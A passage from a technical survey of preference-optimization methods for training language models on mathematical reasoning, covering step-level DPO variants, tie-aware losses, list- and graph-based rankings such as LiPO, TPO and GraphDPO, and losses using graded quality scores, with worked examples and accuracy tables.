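Chen and colleagues also train a value model, a single layer on top of the policy's network, and add a term that pulls the gap between implicit rewards towards the gap between predicted values. One reason to use a separate value model is that the policy overfitted. Its implicit rewards ranked the training pairs almost perfectly but ranked 10,633 pairs from unseen problems poorly.

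According to Liu and colleagues, a related method called MCTS-DPO selects steps with high and low search values, which it bases on the model's evaluation of its own work. If a method only compares which value is higher, the step it rejects may be correct.

### Weighting steps by their scores

Xu and colleagues object that Step-DPO discards useful information by training on one step and ignoring the rest. Full-Step-DPO goes back to pairs of whole solutions but multiplies the gradient of each step by a weight:

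$$\alpha_i = \frac{e^{\gamma r_i}}{\sum_j e^{\gamma r_j}} \ \text{(chosen)}, \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{e^{-\gamma r_i}}{\sum_j e^{-\gamma r_j}} \ \text{(rejected)}$$

Here $r_i$ is a score between 0 and 1 from a process reward model. The highest-scoring steps in the chosen solution get the strongest push upwards, and the lowest-scoring steps in the rejected solution get the strongest push downwards. When $\gamma$ is 0, all steps in a solution have equal weight. When $\gamma$ is very large, only one step in each solution counts.

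The process reward model is easy to train. Xu and colleagues sample 32 solutions to each problem and give every step the label of its solution: 1 if the final answer is right, 0 if it is wrong. These labels are crude, but their errors average out over many solutions. Under the two-fork policy from the previous section, half of the solutions that count ordered pairs end correctly, so the step of counting ordered pairs would score about 0.5, which is its step value.

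Xu and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.5, which keeps the weighting mild: because scores lie between 0 and 1, no step can have more than $e^{0.5} \approx 1.65$ times the weight of another in the same solution. In W, the sound first step would get 44% of the weight and the mistake 56%. In the two-fork model, an update on S over W would still lower H, though by about a third less than with equal weights. Raising $\gamma$ would shift more weight onto the mistake, but they found that accuracy drops when $\gamma$ is too high or too low.

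*CPL* (2024) argues instead that searching for first errors explores too little of the space of possible solutions. Its method, Step-APO, adds advantage estimates to the DPO pairs because the gap between the chosen and rejected steps varies greatly from pair to pair. A step's advantage is how much it raises or lowers the probability of reaching a correct answer. Under the two-fork policy, halving has a value 1.0 higher than stopping, while starting the sum has a value only 0.5 higher than counting ordered pairs. Advantage estimates can capture this difference in gap size, but they don't show that both steps in the second pair are correct.

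### Critical steps and the GPO theorem

Yu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *GPO*, use the advantage to decide where in a solution to make the comparison. GPO stands for guided pivotal optimization. If $Q$ is the step value of a prefix, the advantage of step $s_i$ is

$$A(s_i) = Q(x, s_{\le i}) - Q(x, s_{<i})$$

Yu and colleagues estimate these values from four completions per step and call the step with the highest advantage the critical step. The model then writes new continuations from the end of that step. One that succeeds and one that fails form a pair for the usual DPO loss.

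On the handshake problem, the two-fork policy has a 0.7 chance of success before it writes anything. Counting ordered pairs lowers this to 0.5, an advantage of −0.2, and stopping at 90 then lowers it to 0, an advantage of −0.5. The critical step in W is the count, because it lowers the chance of success by less than stopping does. Continuing from the count yields H and W, so the pair contrasts halving with stopping, as a Step-DPO pair would. In S, the critical step is the start of the sum. Every continuation from there is correct, so it yields no pair.

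The paper also proves a theorem about a simplified version in which DPO compares single steps at every point. Suppose that the prefixes and both candidate steps come from the reference policy, and that the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model with the advantage as the reward. The policy that minimizes the DPO loss is then the one that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\Big[\sum_i \log \pi(s_i \mid x, s_{<i})\; e^{A(s_i)/\beta}\Big]$$

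Per-step DPO amounts to imitating the reference policy's own solutions, with more weight on steps that improve the chance of success. This is a form of advantage-weighted reinforcement learning.

Yu and colleagues' proof follows one from *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning* (2024). First, at each prefix, the policy that maximizes the KL-penalized objective with $A$ as the reward gives each next step a probability proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(s_i \mid x, s_{<i})\, e^{A(s_i)/\beta}$. Second, the weighted objective has the same solution, because a weighted sum of log-probabilities is largest when the probabilities are proportional to the weights.

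The formula has a side effect when applied to the two-fork policy. With $\beta = 0.5$, the probability of starting the sum rises from 0.40 to 0.64, and the probability of halving after the count rises from 0.50 to 0.88. The table compares the result with the best policy when whole solutions are rewarded 1 for S, 1 for H and 0 for W.

| Policy | S | H | W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
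| Best for whole-solution rewards | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.05 |
| Best for step advantages | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.04 |

The two trained policies are about equally accurate, but whole-solution rewards keep the ratio of S to H at 4:3, while step advantages move it to about 2:1. The advantages come from the reference policy, which stops at 90 half the time, so they make counting ordered pairs look like a poor first step, even though the trained policy would go on to halve the count 88% of the time.

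The theorem also requires the right proportion of noise in the labels. If the step with the higher advantage wins every comparison, the fitted gap becomes infinite, as it did for whole solutions, and the best policy does not count ordered pairs. GPO as trained avoids this problem because it labels continuations by their final answers and always pairs a right one with a wrong one. For the same reason, the theorem's guarantee does not cover the trained method.

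### Accuracy compared with DPO

The table shows percent accuracy on MATH in experiments that compared a step-based method with whole-solution DPO. The GPO figures are for a subset of 500 problems.

| Method | Starting model | Before | DPO | Step-based method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-DPO | Qwen2-7B-SFT | 54.8 | 55.0 | 55.8 |
| Step-DPO | Qwen2-72B-SFT | 61.7 | 62.5 | 64.1 |
| Step-Controlled DPO | Mistral-7B, fine-tuned | 43.2 | 45.7 | 47.7 |
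| SVPO | DeepSeekMath-Base-7B, fine-tuned | 56.9 | 57.1 | 59.5 |
| Full-Step-DPO | Qwen2-7B-SFT | 53.9 | 20.0 | 55.4 |
| GPO | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 71.6 | 82.4 | 86.8 |

The step-based method scores highest in every row of the table, but most of its leads over DPO are small, and some may have other causes. Lai and colleagues used 5,000 pairs for this comparison. With the full dataset, their 72-billion-parameter model reached 64.7%.

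Lu and colleagues gave DPO as much data as their own method, so extra data can't explain their method's advantage. On two other 7-billion-parameter models, however, their method beat the better of two DPO runs by only 0.3 and 0.4 points. They also coloured the tokens of several wrong solutions by implicit reward. One solution had interpreted "4 less than a dozen" as 4 × (12 − 4), and the colouring highlighted that expression for the model trained on step-controlled pairs but not for the DPO model. This is direct evidence that their method locates errors more accurately, though it comes from a handful of examples.

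SVPO scores 2.4 points higher than DPO, but only 1.2 points higher without the term that ties the policy to the value model. Much of the gain may therefore come from the value model rather than the step pairs.

DPO's collapse to 20% in the experiment by Xu and colleagues is hard to interpret, because Lai and colleagues trained a model of the same name with DPO and saw a slight improvement. The training settings may explain some of the difference. Xu and colleagues used a $\beta$ of 0.05, which ties the policy only loosely to the reference policy, whereas Lai and colleagues used 0.4 for Step-DPO at this size. Whatever the cause, the 35-point lead over DPO in that row is weak evidence that comparing steps helps.

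Xu and colleagues retested Step-DPO on four models. It raised MATH accuracy by about 1 point on three of them and lowered it by 0.8 points on the fourth, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. On a set of undergraduate science problems, it reduced one model's accuracy from 10.7% to 7.0%. Full-Step-DPO beat Step-DPO on MATH for all four models, by 0.3 to 3.2 points.

GPO has the largest credible lead. Yu and colleagues added it to five training algorithms and tested each on seven datasets, and accuracy rose in all 35 comparisons. An ablation shows that the choice of step matters. With PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, accuracy on MATH was 79.6% for PPO alone, 79.9% when restarting from a random step, and 87.9% when restarting from the critical step. Because of the rollouts, preparing the preference data takes about 1.8 times as long.

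Whether the selected steps are the ones the theory describes is less clear. Yu and colleagues showed 50 students five failed solutions and asked which of four steps was most critical to the failure. Between 44% and 88% picked GPO's step, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. But in one problem, GPO's step contains the mistake itself, counting six rest stops on a drive that needs five. A mistake should usually lower the chance of success, so a step that contains one should seldom have the highest advantage. Noise in estimates from four completions could explain the choice.

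The 2024 scores are now mainly of historical interest. Lai and colleagues' best model, with 72 billion parameters, scored 70.8% on MATH. A year later, GPO's 7-billion-parameter starting model scored 71.6% on the 500-problem subset before any GPO training. Researchers still use step pairs, and have applied them beyond mathematics. Liu and colleagues describe CausalFlow, which changes individual steps in an agent's failed run to find the one that caused the failure, then pairs that step with a corrected version.

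A later survey, *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026), concludes that step-aware preferences produce more faithful and interpretable reasoning than training on final answers alone. The experiments above mostly measured final-answer accuracy, so they offer little support for that broader conclusion. According to Wang and colleagues, a policy trained with DPO on a fixed set of pairs cannot discover better solutions outside that set, and step pairs have the same problem. GPO's version for PPO avoids this limitation by collecting new rollouts as the policy changes.

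### Which fork the pair compares

The two-fork model shows when a step pair helps. The table uses the same units as before, and its last column gives the change in the total probability of a correct answer, up to the same common factor.

| Pair | S | H | W | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve over stop, after counting 90 | 0 | +0.50 | −0.50 | +0.15 |
| Start the sum over count pairs, at the start | +0.60 | −0.40 | −0.40 | +0.12 |
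| S over W, as whole solutions | +0.60 | −0.15 | −0.65 | +0.20 |

Preferring "halve" to "stop" raises H and leaves S unchanged, as the pair H over W does. If training continued until the policy always chose "halve" over "stop", H would rise to 0.6 and S would stay at 0.4, so no correct path would lose probability.

Preferring the first step of S to the first step of H lowers H, a valid path, by 0.40, versus 0.15 when DPO compares S with W as whole solutions. The whole-solution pair rejects the actual mistake, which offsets part of H's drop. The step pair at the first fork contains no mistake, and it improves accuracy less than either of the other pairs.

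Step-DPO would not create that pair if its judge works properly, because the judge looks for an incorrect step and counting ordered pairs is correct. A method that always prefers the higher-value step would create it. Labels also vary between versions of the same method. Mohsin and colleagues used Step-DPO as a baseline but took their labels from a process reward model based on rollouts.

The value gap at the first fork exists only because the policy often fails at the second. If the policy learned to halve nine times in ten, the gap would shrink from 0.5 to 0.1. Training at the second fork therefore removes most of the reason to prefer S, but a dataset collected before that training would still contain the old preference.

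In a real model the forks share parameters, so an update to the choice between halving and stopping can also change how the model opens a solution. Two candidate steps after the same prefix may also share much of their wording, which risks likelihood displacement. Chen and colleagues guard against damage from preference training by adding a supervised loss on correct solutions and weighting it five times as heavily as the DPO term.

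Step pairs fix misplaced blame when both steps follow the same prefix and the rejected step contains little besides a real error. If both steps are valid and the label reflects only which one succeeds more often, the pair ranks one correct solution above another at the point where they diverge, before either is finished.

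## Ranking several solutions at once with lists, trees and graphs

Methods that compare single steps still use pairs. Other researchers trace the problem to an earlier stage, when developers split a set of solutions into pairs. A policy usually writes several solutions to each training problem. If three of eight are right, they form 15 pairs of a right and a wrong solution and 13 pairs in which both are right or both are wrong. A DPO dataset may keep only one of these 28 pairs. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, note that the developers of Qwen2 kept the best and worst of several responses to each prompt, and that those of Llama 3 discarded pairs of similar quality.

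A complete set of pairs holds no less information than a ranking, because the ranking can be rebuilt from the pairs. Splitting a ranked set into pairs does harm only if developers discard some of the pairs, have no way to record ties, or weight the pairs wrongly in training.

### Ties as a third outcome

The smallest repair keeps pairs and adds a third label. Guo, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *TODO*, start from a model that Rao and Kupper proposed in 1967 for judges who cannot perceive small differences. Let $d$ be the reward of $y_1$ minus the reward of $y_2$, and let $\alpha$ be a threshold that a lead must clear:

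$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sigma(d - \alpha), \qquad P(y_2 \succ y_1) = \sigma(-d - \alpha)$$

The remaining probability goes to a tie. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the value used in TODO, two equally good responses tie 24% of the time and each wins 38% of the time. Setting $\alpha = 0$ removes ties and gives the Bradley-Terry model.

As in DPO, the loss is the negative log of the probability of the recorded label, where $d$ is now the margin between implicit rewards. On a pair labelled as a tie, the gradient pushes this margin towards zero with strength $\sigma(\alpha + d) - \sigma(\alpha - d)$. If the implicit reward of S exceeds that of H by 1, the strength is 0.44, and the update lowers S's reward and raises H's. At a margin of zero, the gradient is zero, whereas plain DPO would push the two rewards apart with a weight of 0.5.

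A single tie label therefore holds S and H at their reference ratio of 4:3, which DPO can do only with labels in both directions. Answer-checked pairs do not determine this ratio, but the tie label does, because the loss on the tied pair is lowest when S and H have equal implicit rewards, however far W falls. As with evenly split labels, the dataset also needs a comparison with W to show that S and H are correct.

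Experiments support the tie label, though only outside mathematics. Chen, Yang and colleagues had a 7-billion-parameter model write 32 translations of each sentence. They paired the translations with the highest and lowest automatic quality scores as a clear pair, and the two different translations with the closest scores as a tied pair. Adding the tied pairs to DPO's data, with one translation labelled the winner even though the two were nearly equal in score, lowered translation quality at almost every distance from the reference policy. Two versions of DPO with a tie label used the same pairs without this drop in quality.

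The results for TODO are less clear. Guo, Yin and colleagues trained two models on chat data in which 0%, 10%, 20% or 30% of the pairs were ties (GPT-4 had given both responses the same score). On MT Bench, a set of open-ended questions that GPT-4 grades out of 10, TODO beat DPO in seven of the eight comparisons. But the Mistral model trained with TODO did best with no ties in its data, scoring 6.74, and dropped to 6.24 with 30% ties. TODO's lead over DPO without ties (6.74 against 6.46) must come from its threshold, which also changes the loss on ordinary pairs.

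### From pairs to lists

Other methods train on a whole ranking. Most of them begin with the Plackett-Luce model, which treats a ranking as a series of choices: pick the best of all the responses, remove it, pick the best of the rest, and so on. For $n$ responses in ranked order, the probability of the ranking is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \succ \dots \succ y_n) = \prod_{k=1}^{n-1} \frac{e^{r_k}}{\sum_{i=k}^{n} e^{r_i}}$$

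where $r_k$ is the reward of the response in position $k$. With two responses this is the Bradley-Terry model. If S and H have rewards of 1 and W has a reward of 0, the order S, H, W has a probability of 0.42 × 0.73 = 0.31, and so does the order H, S, W.

The model cannot represent ties, so a dataset must record one of these two orders. Suppose it records S, H, W, and the three implicit rewards start equal. The gradient then pushes S up by 0.67 and H up by only 0.17, and pushes W down by 0.83. Continued training on that one list widens the gap between the rewards of S and H without limit, just as training on a single label for the pair would. In statistics, *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties* (2019) addresses this by extending a tie-aware model for pairs to choices among more than two items, but the list methods below do not use it.

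In *Preference Ranking Optimization for Human Alignment*, Song, Yu and colleagues (2023) criticize developers for splitting longer rankings into pairs. Their method, PRO, applies the Plackett-Luce formula with a response's average log-probability per token as the reward, and adds a supervised term for the best response. It is unrelated to proximalized preference optimization, which is also abbreviated PRO.

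"Preference Ranking Optimization for Human Alignment" compares its list-based method, PRO, with the pairwise method DPO by training a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on dialogue and scoring its replies with a reward model. With two responses per prompt, PRO scored 55.4 and DPO 52.8. Ranking a longer list cannot explain this lead, because two responses form only one pair. With a third response added, DPO led by 0.6 points when that response came from Alpaca, a small chat model, and PRO led by 3.9 when it came from ChatGPT.

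Liu, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *LiPO*, borrow from learning to rank, the field that trains search engines to order documents for a query. They point out that earlier methods ignore the size of quality differences. Three responses with scores of 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01 get the same treatment as three with scores of 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49. Their preferred loss weights each pair:

$$L = \sum_{v_i > v_j} \lambda_{ij} \log\big(1 + e^{-(s_i - s_j)}\big), \qquad \lambda_{ij} = \big|2^{v_i} - 2^{v_j}\big| \, \big|c_i - c_j\big|$$

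Here $s_i$ is the implicit reward of response $i$, $v_i$ is its quality score, and $c_i = 1/\log(1 + p_i)$, where $p_i$ is the response's current rank by implicit reward. The first factor of the lambda weight $\lambda_{ij}$ grows with the difference in quality, and the second is largest for pairs that involve the top of the list. The sum covers only pairs with unequal scores, so tied pairs contribute nothing.

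This loss is still a sum over pairs, and the experiments suggest that the weights matter more than the list format. Liu, Qin and colleagues sampled eight responses per prompt and trained DPO on every pair. On a summarization task, a reward model scored DPO's output above a reference text 88.5% of the time. Training on the full list with the Plackett-Luce loss did no better, at 88.3%, while the lambda-weighted loss reached 90.6%. The three methods ranked in the same order on dialogue.

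### TPO and its judge

*TPO* (tree preference optimization) applies the lambda-weighted loss to mathematics. Liao and colleagues started from the 10,795 problems in the Step-DPO dataset, each with one correct and one incorrect solution. They had Qwen2-7B-Instruct write eight more solutions per problem, branching from intermediate steps of the correct solution, so that the ten solutions form a tree. ChatGPT then scored each solution from −100 to 100.

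The scores can distinguish a nearly correct solution from a hopelessly wrong one, information that Liao and colleagues say DPO wastes. They also distinguish between correct solutions. The prompt tells ChatGPT to justify each score by comparing the solution in detail with a single reference answer, so a valid solution that uses another method may well score lower. For example, H is at a disadvantage if the reference is S.

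The lambda weight can magnify a small difference of this kind, so that most of the upward push goes to whichever correct solution the policy already ranks higher. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 1, S scores 0.95, H 0.85 and W 0.10, and that the implicit rewards are still almost equal but rank the three in that order. The weight is then 0.62 for S over W, 0.14 for H over W and 0.07 for S over H. Summed over the pairs, the gradient pushes S up by 0.34 and H by 0.03. If H ranked first and S second, the pushes would be 0.23 for H and 0.12 for S.

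An example in the paper shows another weakness of the scores. The problem asks for a sum of complex numbers that includes the product (5 + 3i)(5 − 3i). Liao and colleagues describe two of the responses as following the correct steps, and rank one above the other. But both responses calculate the product as 16 instead of 34, so both arrive at 22 − 8i instead of 40 − 8i. The ranking therefore treats two wrong solutions as correct, and puts them in order when they should be tied.

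TPO's other component, the adaptive step reward, is supposed to direct training towards the steps that distinguish two solutions. It multiplies the margin at each step by

$$w_k = 1 + \cos\big(\mathrm{emb}(s_k^i),\, \mathrm{emb}(s_k^j)\big)$$

where $\mathrm{emb}$ turns a step into a vector that represents its meaning, and $s_k^i$ and $s_k^j$ are the $k$-th steps of the two solutions. The cosine is close to 1 for steps with similar meanings and close to 0 for unrelated ones. Similar steps therefore get almost twice the weight of unrelated steps, which is the reverse of favouring distinctive ones.

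Identical steps after the same prefix still cancel at any weight. The rule could also help when a wrong step closely resembles a right one, such as when a minus sign is dropped. But it gives the same extra weight to two correct steps that differ only in wording.

Liao and colleagues report that the mechanism leaves a smaller margin between responses with similar meanings, which the loss can explain. In a pair with one step each, a weight of 2 doubles the initial push. It also brings the loss close to zero sooner, so once the unweighted margin passes 0.88, the push is weaker than with a weight of 1. But within a pair of longer solutions, the similar steps always get the larger share of the push. The comparison assumes that step $k$ of one solution corresponds to step $k$ of the other, which isn't true of S and H.

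The table gives the average accuracy of Qwen2-7B-Instruct on four mathematics datasets after different kinds of training.

| Training | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 45.23 |
| DPO, one pair per problem | 50.89 |
| Plackett-Luce loss on the list | 51.62 |
| TPO without list ranking | 51.99 |
| DPO, best solution against each of the others | 53.27 |
| TPO without the step reward | 54.00 |
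| TPO | 54.43 |

TPO scores 3.54 points higher than ordinary DPO, but training DPO on nine pairs per problem instead of one closes 2.38 points of that gap. The lambda-weighted list adds another 0.73, and the step reward adds the remaining 0.43. In the ablations, removing list ranking lowers the score by 2.44 points, and removing the step reward lowers it by 0.43. The step reward's effect is small but was statistically significant on all four datasets over 20 runs with and without it.

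TPO improved the same model's mathematics but lowered its accuracy on HumanEval, a test of short Python programs, from 75.00% to 65.85%. DPO also lowered it, to 68.32%. Liao and colleagues suspect that the model forgot some of what it had learned about programming. But accuracy on another programming test rose from 58.90% to 61.65%, and a model that specialized in mathematics improved on HumanEval.

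### Equivalence classes in GraphDPO

When an answer check replaces the judge, all correct solutions get the same score. *Beyond Pairs* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) introduces GraphDPO, a method designed for such ties. It sorts the rollouts for a problem into equivalence classes by score and draws an edge from each rollout to every rollout in a lower class, with no edges inside a class. For mathematics there are only two classes, right and wrong.

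Each rollout $i$ that beats at least one other has a local loss:

$$\ell_i = -s_i + \log \sum_{k \in \{i\} \cup N(i)} e^{s_k}$$

where $N(i)$ is the set of rollouts in lower classes. This is the negative log of the probability of choosing $i$ from a group that contains only itself and the rollouts it beats. The loss for the problem is the average of the local losses.

Suppose the policy already favours S, so that the implicit rewards are 2 for S, 0 for H and 0 for W. The local loss for S pushes it up by $1 - e^2/(e^2 + 1) = 0.12$. The one for H pushes it up by $1 - 1/(1 + 1) = 0.50$. The correct path that lags behind gets the stronger push. A Plackett-Luce loss on the same rewards depends on which arbitrary order the dataset records:

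| Loss | S | H | W |
|---|---|---|---|
| GraphDPO, before averaging | +0.12 | +0.50 | −0.62 |
| Plackett-Luce, order S, H, W | +0.21 | +0.39 | −0.61 |
| Plackett-Luce, order H, S, W | −0.67 | +0.89 | −0.23 |

In the last row, training pushes the correct path S down harder than the wrong path W.

LiPO's lambda-weighted loss also skips ties, although Liu, Sun and colleagues describe LiPO as another method that assumes a strict order. LiPO differs in its weights. If H ranks just ahead of W, its loss pushes S and H up by almost the same amount, because the weight on the top position offsets H's larger shortfall.

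The help for H doesn't require a graph either. With a single wrong solution, GraphDPO's local losses are the DPO losses for S over W and H over W, so DPO on both pairs would produce the same 0.12 and 0.50. GraphDPO differs from DPO when there are several wrong solutions. Suppose the correct solution has an implicit reward of 0, one wrong solution has 2, and four other wrong solutions have 0. GraphDPO pushes the wrong solution at 2 down more than seven times as hard as each of the other wrong ones, whereas DPO on all five pairs pushes it down less than twice as hard.

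Leaving out an edge is also weaker than recording a tie. If S and H have implicit rewards of 2 and 0, a TODO tie label would push S down and H up, each by 0.74. GraphDPO has no term that compares the two. As W becomes very unlikely, GraphDPO's loss approaches zero for any fixed division of probability between S and H, as DPO's does.

Sampling can reverse the advantage of the lagging path. GraphDPO trains on rollouts from the current policy, so a path that doesn't appear in the sample gets no push. If the policy generates H 5% of the time, about two thirds of eight-rollout samples will contain no H. If it generates S 80% of the time, S appears 16 times as often as H, and 16 pushes of 0.12 total 1.92, almost four times the single push of 0.50 for H.

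### Accuracy with eight rollouts

Liu, Sun and colleagues compared GraphDPO with other methods on two 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 models, one for mathematics and one for programming. Each training method below the first row used eight rollouts per problem. MATH-500 is a 500-problem subset of MATH, and APPS contains programming problems with hidden tests. SWEPO contrasts weighted groups of good and bad responses.

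| Method | GSM8K | MATH-500 | APPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 80.9 | 32.8 | 44.2 |
| DPO | 87.1 | 82.7 | 68.4 |
| GRPO | 85.6 | 84.0 | 68.7 |
| PRO | 88.8 | 82.3 | 68.8 |
| LiPO | 89.7 | 85.4 | 69.0 |
| SWEPO | 91.3 | 85.0 | 67.4 |
| GraphDPO | 92.4 | 87.4 | 72.9 |
| GraphDPO with reference solutions | 92.8 | 88.9 | 73.8 |

In the last row, each graph also contains a verified solution as a node ranked above every wrong rollout. The paper's headline lead of 3.47 points over LiPO on MATH-500 was measured with this extra data. Without it, the lead is 2.0 points, which is still much larger than the variation between runs.

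DPO had the same number of rollouts but trained only on the best and worst of the eight, so the comparison is less even than it looks. TPO's results show how much DPO can gain from more pairs. The starting model also scored very low on MATH-500. It writes long chains of reasoning, and the experiment limited responses to 2,000 tokens, so some of every method's improvement may come from learning to finish within the limit.

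A smaller test isolates the effect of forcing an order on tied solutions. With two rollouts, PRO and GraphDPO have the same loss when one solution is right and the other wrong. When both are right or both are wrong, PRO still ranks one above the other, while GraphDPO skips the pair. PRO reached 86.7% on GSM8K and GraphDPO reached 88.8%. Each figure comes from one training run, but the gap of about two points is direct evidence that ranking tied solutions lowers accuracy in reasoning.

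On APPS, a program's class depends on the share of hidden tests it passes, so graphs can have more than two layers. Programs that pass the same share are in the same class, even if they pass different tests. In one example, two of eight programs pass every test, three pass 60% and three pass none. If all eight start with equal implicit rewards, the local losses push each fully correct program up by 0.86 and each 60% program up by 0.46, even though the 60% programs are still wrong.

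Liu, Sun and colleagues argue that this depth explains their larger lead on APPS. Compared with the starting model, pass rates rose by 16.8 points on problems with two layers, 25.9 on those with three and 36.2 on those with four or more. These gains are not measured against another training method, and problems on which the model's programs vary widely may be easier to improve. Only 13 of the 400 problems had four or more layers. The two-layer group also seems to include single-layer problems, because it has 329 members but, according to the paper, only 47% of the 400 problems had two layers or more.

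All of these tests measured accuracy. Liu, Sun and colleagues say their method lets several distinct correct solutions coexist. The loss does remove one cause of conflict between such solutions, but the researchers did not count how many different solutions the trained model could still write. A later section covers experiments that made this count.

### Blame for steps in a set

A set gives more evidence about whole solutions than a pair does, but each wrong solution still has only one label. In the two-fork model, GraphDPO's first update on S, H and W goes in the same direction as the combined update from the pairs S over W and H over W, so both correct paths become more likely. The probability of counting 90 ordered pairs falls, even though that step is correct. H becomes more likely only because comparing it with W raises the probability of halving. If the sample contains S and W but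 no H, the update is the same as for the single pair S over W, which makes H less likely.

A tree of solutions contains information about steps because it shows where the solutions branch. In *Chain of Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2024) use these branches to make pairs of steps. Their model generates ten possible next steps at each point, rates them itself and searches for a complete path. Each step on a selected path is labelled as chosen, and the alternatives to it that are on no selected path are labelled as rejected. Training on these pairs raised average accuracy by up to 4.3% across question answering, fact checking and arithmetic. But if the search selects only S, the first step of H is labelled as rejected even though nothing is wrong with it.

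## Replacing labels with graded quality scores

TPO uses its judge scores to weight a ranking. Mohsin and colleagues, who object to giving a near miss and a hopeless solution the same label, base training on the score itself. Their scores, which they call utilities, range from 0 to 1. A near miss would score about 0.5 and a hopeless solution about 0.2. They call the method continuous-utility DPO (CU-DPO).

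### Eight strategies and two training phases

Mohsin and colleagues took 150 problems from each of the datasets DeepMath, HARDMath2 and ProofNet. ProofNet's problems require proofs. For each problem, a model wrote eight solutions, one for each of eight prompts. The prompts call for direct calculation, step-by-step reasoning, working backwards from the goal, an unusual alternative method, repeated checking, algebra, numerical trial and pattern-spotting, or reasoning from concepts. On the handshake problem, the numerical prompt might lead a model to count the handshakes among two, three and four people (1, 3 and 6) and extend the pattern.

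A 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model then judged all 3,600 solutions on correctness, efficiency and coherence, and combined the three marks into one score, with the most weight on correctness. The 1,247 solutions that scored below 0.4 went back to a model for repair. The repair prompt includes a statement that the solution is wrong or incomplete and an instruction to correct it while keeping the same strategy, but not the score or the right answer. Within five rounds, the same judge scored 88% of these solutions at 0.6 or higher.

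Training has two phases. The first teaches the model to choose a strategy by pairing the highest-scoring of the eight original solutions with each of the other seven, which makes 3,150 pairs. The second is meant to teach the model to carry out a strategy well, so each pair should contain two solutions that use the same strategy, usually an original and its repair. Mohsin and colleagues separate the phases because a pair that differs in both strategy and execution doesn't show which difference mattered.

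The published counts don't match this plan. Of the 2,680 pairs in the second phase, 1,989 contain two original solutions. Each strategy produced only one original solution per problem, so these pairs must compare different strategies. About three quarters of the second-phase pairs therefore mix the two signals that the design was supposed to separate.

### Whether the implicit reward recovers the score

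The main theoretical claim is that after training, a solution's implicit reward equals its score plus a constant that depends only on the problem. Write $\Delta U$ for the gap between two scores and $m$ for the margin between the two implicit rewards. Suppose the Bradley-Terry model holds with the score as the reward, so that the better solution wins a comparison with probability $p = \sigma(\Delta U)$. The average DPO loss and its slope are then

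$$L(m) = -p\log\sigma(m) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-m), \qquad L'(m) = \sigma(m) - p$$

The slope is zero only where $\sigma(m) = p$, which means $m = \Delta U$. If this holds for every pair, the implicit rewards of all solutions to a problem differ from their scores by the same constant. The constant has no effect, since only differences in reward matter.

The derivation is sound, but it requires the lower-scoring solution to be chosen some of the time. In CU-DPO's pairs, the higher-scoring solution is always chosen, so $p = 1$ and the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, whether the scores differ by 0.01 or by 0.7. Training therefore pushes the margin to grow without limit, as it does when each pair has a single label.

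The score gap also doesn't appear in the loss. CU-DPO uses the scores to select training pairs and to decide which solution in each pair is preferred, then trains with the ordinary DPO loss. A pair that matches the best solution with a near miss therefore starts with the same weight as a pair that matches it with a hopeless solution.

Mohsin and colleagues report that implicit rewards rise almost linearly with scores ($R^2 = 0.97$), which is evidence that training puts solutions in roughly the right order. But the claim also requires a slope of 1, which $R^2$ does not measure.

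Drawing the labels at random with probability $\sigma(\Delta U)$ would satisfy the derivation, but the labels would often favor the worse solution. Two scores between 0 and 1 can differ by at most 1, and $\sigma(1)$ is 0.73, so even a perfect solution would lose to a worthless one in 27% of comparisons. At the average gap in the first phase, 0.214, the better solution would win only 55% of the time. Multiplying the scores by a constant greater than 1 would raise these win rates, but someone would have to choose the constant or estimate it from repeated judgments.

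The cap limits the labels but not the policy, because the best policy divides the gap between scores by $\beta$. Suppose the judge gives H 0.9 and S 0.8 because H is more efficient. If the implicit reward did recover these scores, the ratio of H to S would move from 3:4 to about 2:1 at $\beta = 0.1$, the value in the second phase. So even if the theory held, two correct solutions would keep their ratio only if the judge scored them equally.

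### Losses that use the size of the gap

Other researchers have put the strength of a preference into the loss. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024) did this in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* because some preferred responses are only slightly better than the alternative, while others are much better. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) object in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that such methods still infer the strength from a reward model fitted to plain comparisons.

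Whitfill and Slocum also prove that comparisons alone can't always identify the best model. For example, one model might correct a dangerous medical error on one prompt, while another has better style on a second prompt. Two developers can agree about which response is better on each prompt and still prefer different models, because they weigh the prompts differently. Their comparisons are identical, so any algorithm that uses only comparisons must pick the same model for both developers, and one of them will get the wrong model.

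To measure strength directly, they asked five people how much they would pay to get the better response instead of the worse one, for more than 25,000 pairs. By the labelers' own account, this took 6–10% longer than a plain comparison. The loss then fits the margin to the stated amount $w$:

$$L = (m - w)^2$$

This loss has a finite target. If a judge rates S and H as equally good, $w$ and the target margin are both 0, so one judgment is enough to keep their ratio at 4:3, as with a tie label.

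In a chat experiment, the model that Whitfill and Slocum trained this way favored the preferred response about as often as a DPO model did (51.6% against 51.1%). When they weighted each pair by willingness to pay, the rates were 56.7% and 52.8%, so the benefit came from getting the important cases right. That matters less in mathematics, where an answer check usually counts every problem equally. Scores would have to help there by distinguishing between solutions to the same problem.

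Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, combine both kinds of label. One of their losses, ML-RDPO, is

$$L = -\log\sigma(m) + \frac{(m-g)^2}{2V}$$

where $g$ is the gap between two ratings and $V$ is the variance of that gap. The less reliable the ratings, the larger $V$ should be and the less the second term counts. Suppose a dataset labels S as better than H but rates them equally. With the values that Viano and colleagues used in their experiments, $V = 0.01$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the loss is lowest at a margin of about 0.005. This moves the ratio of S to H only from 1.33 to 1.40, whereas the DPO term alone would push it up without limit.

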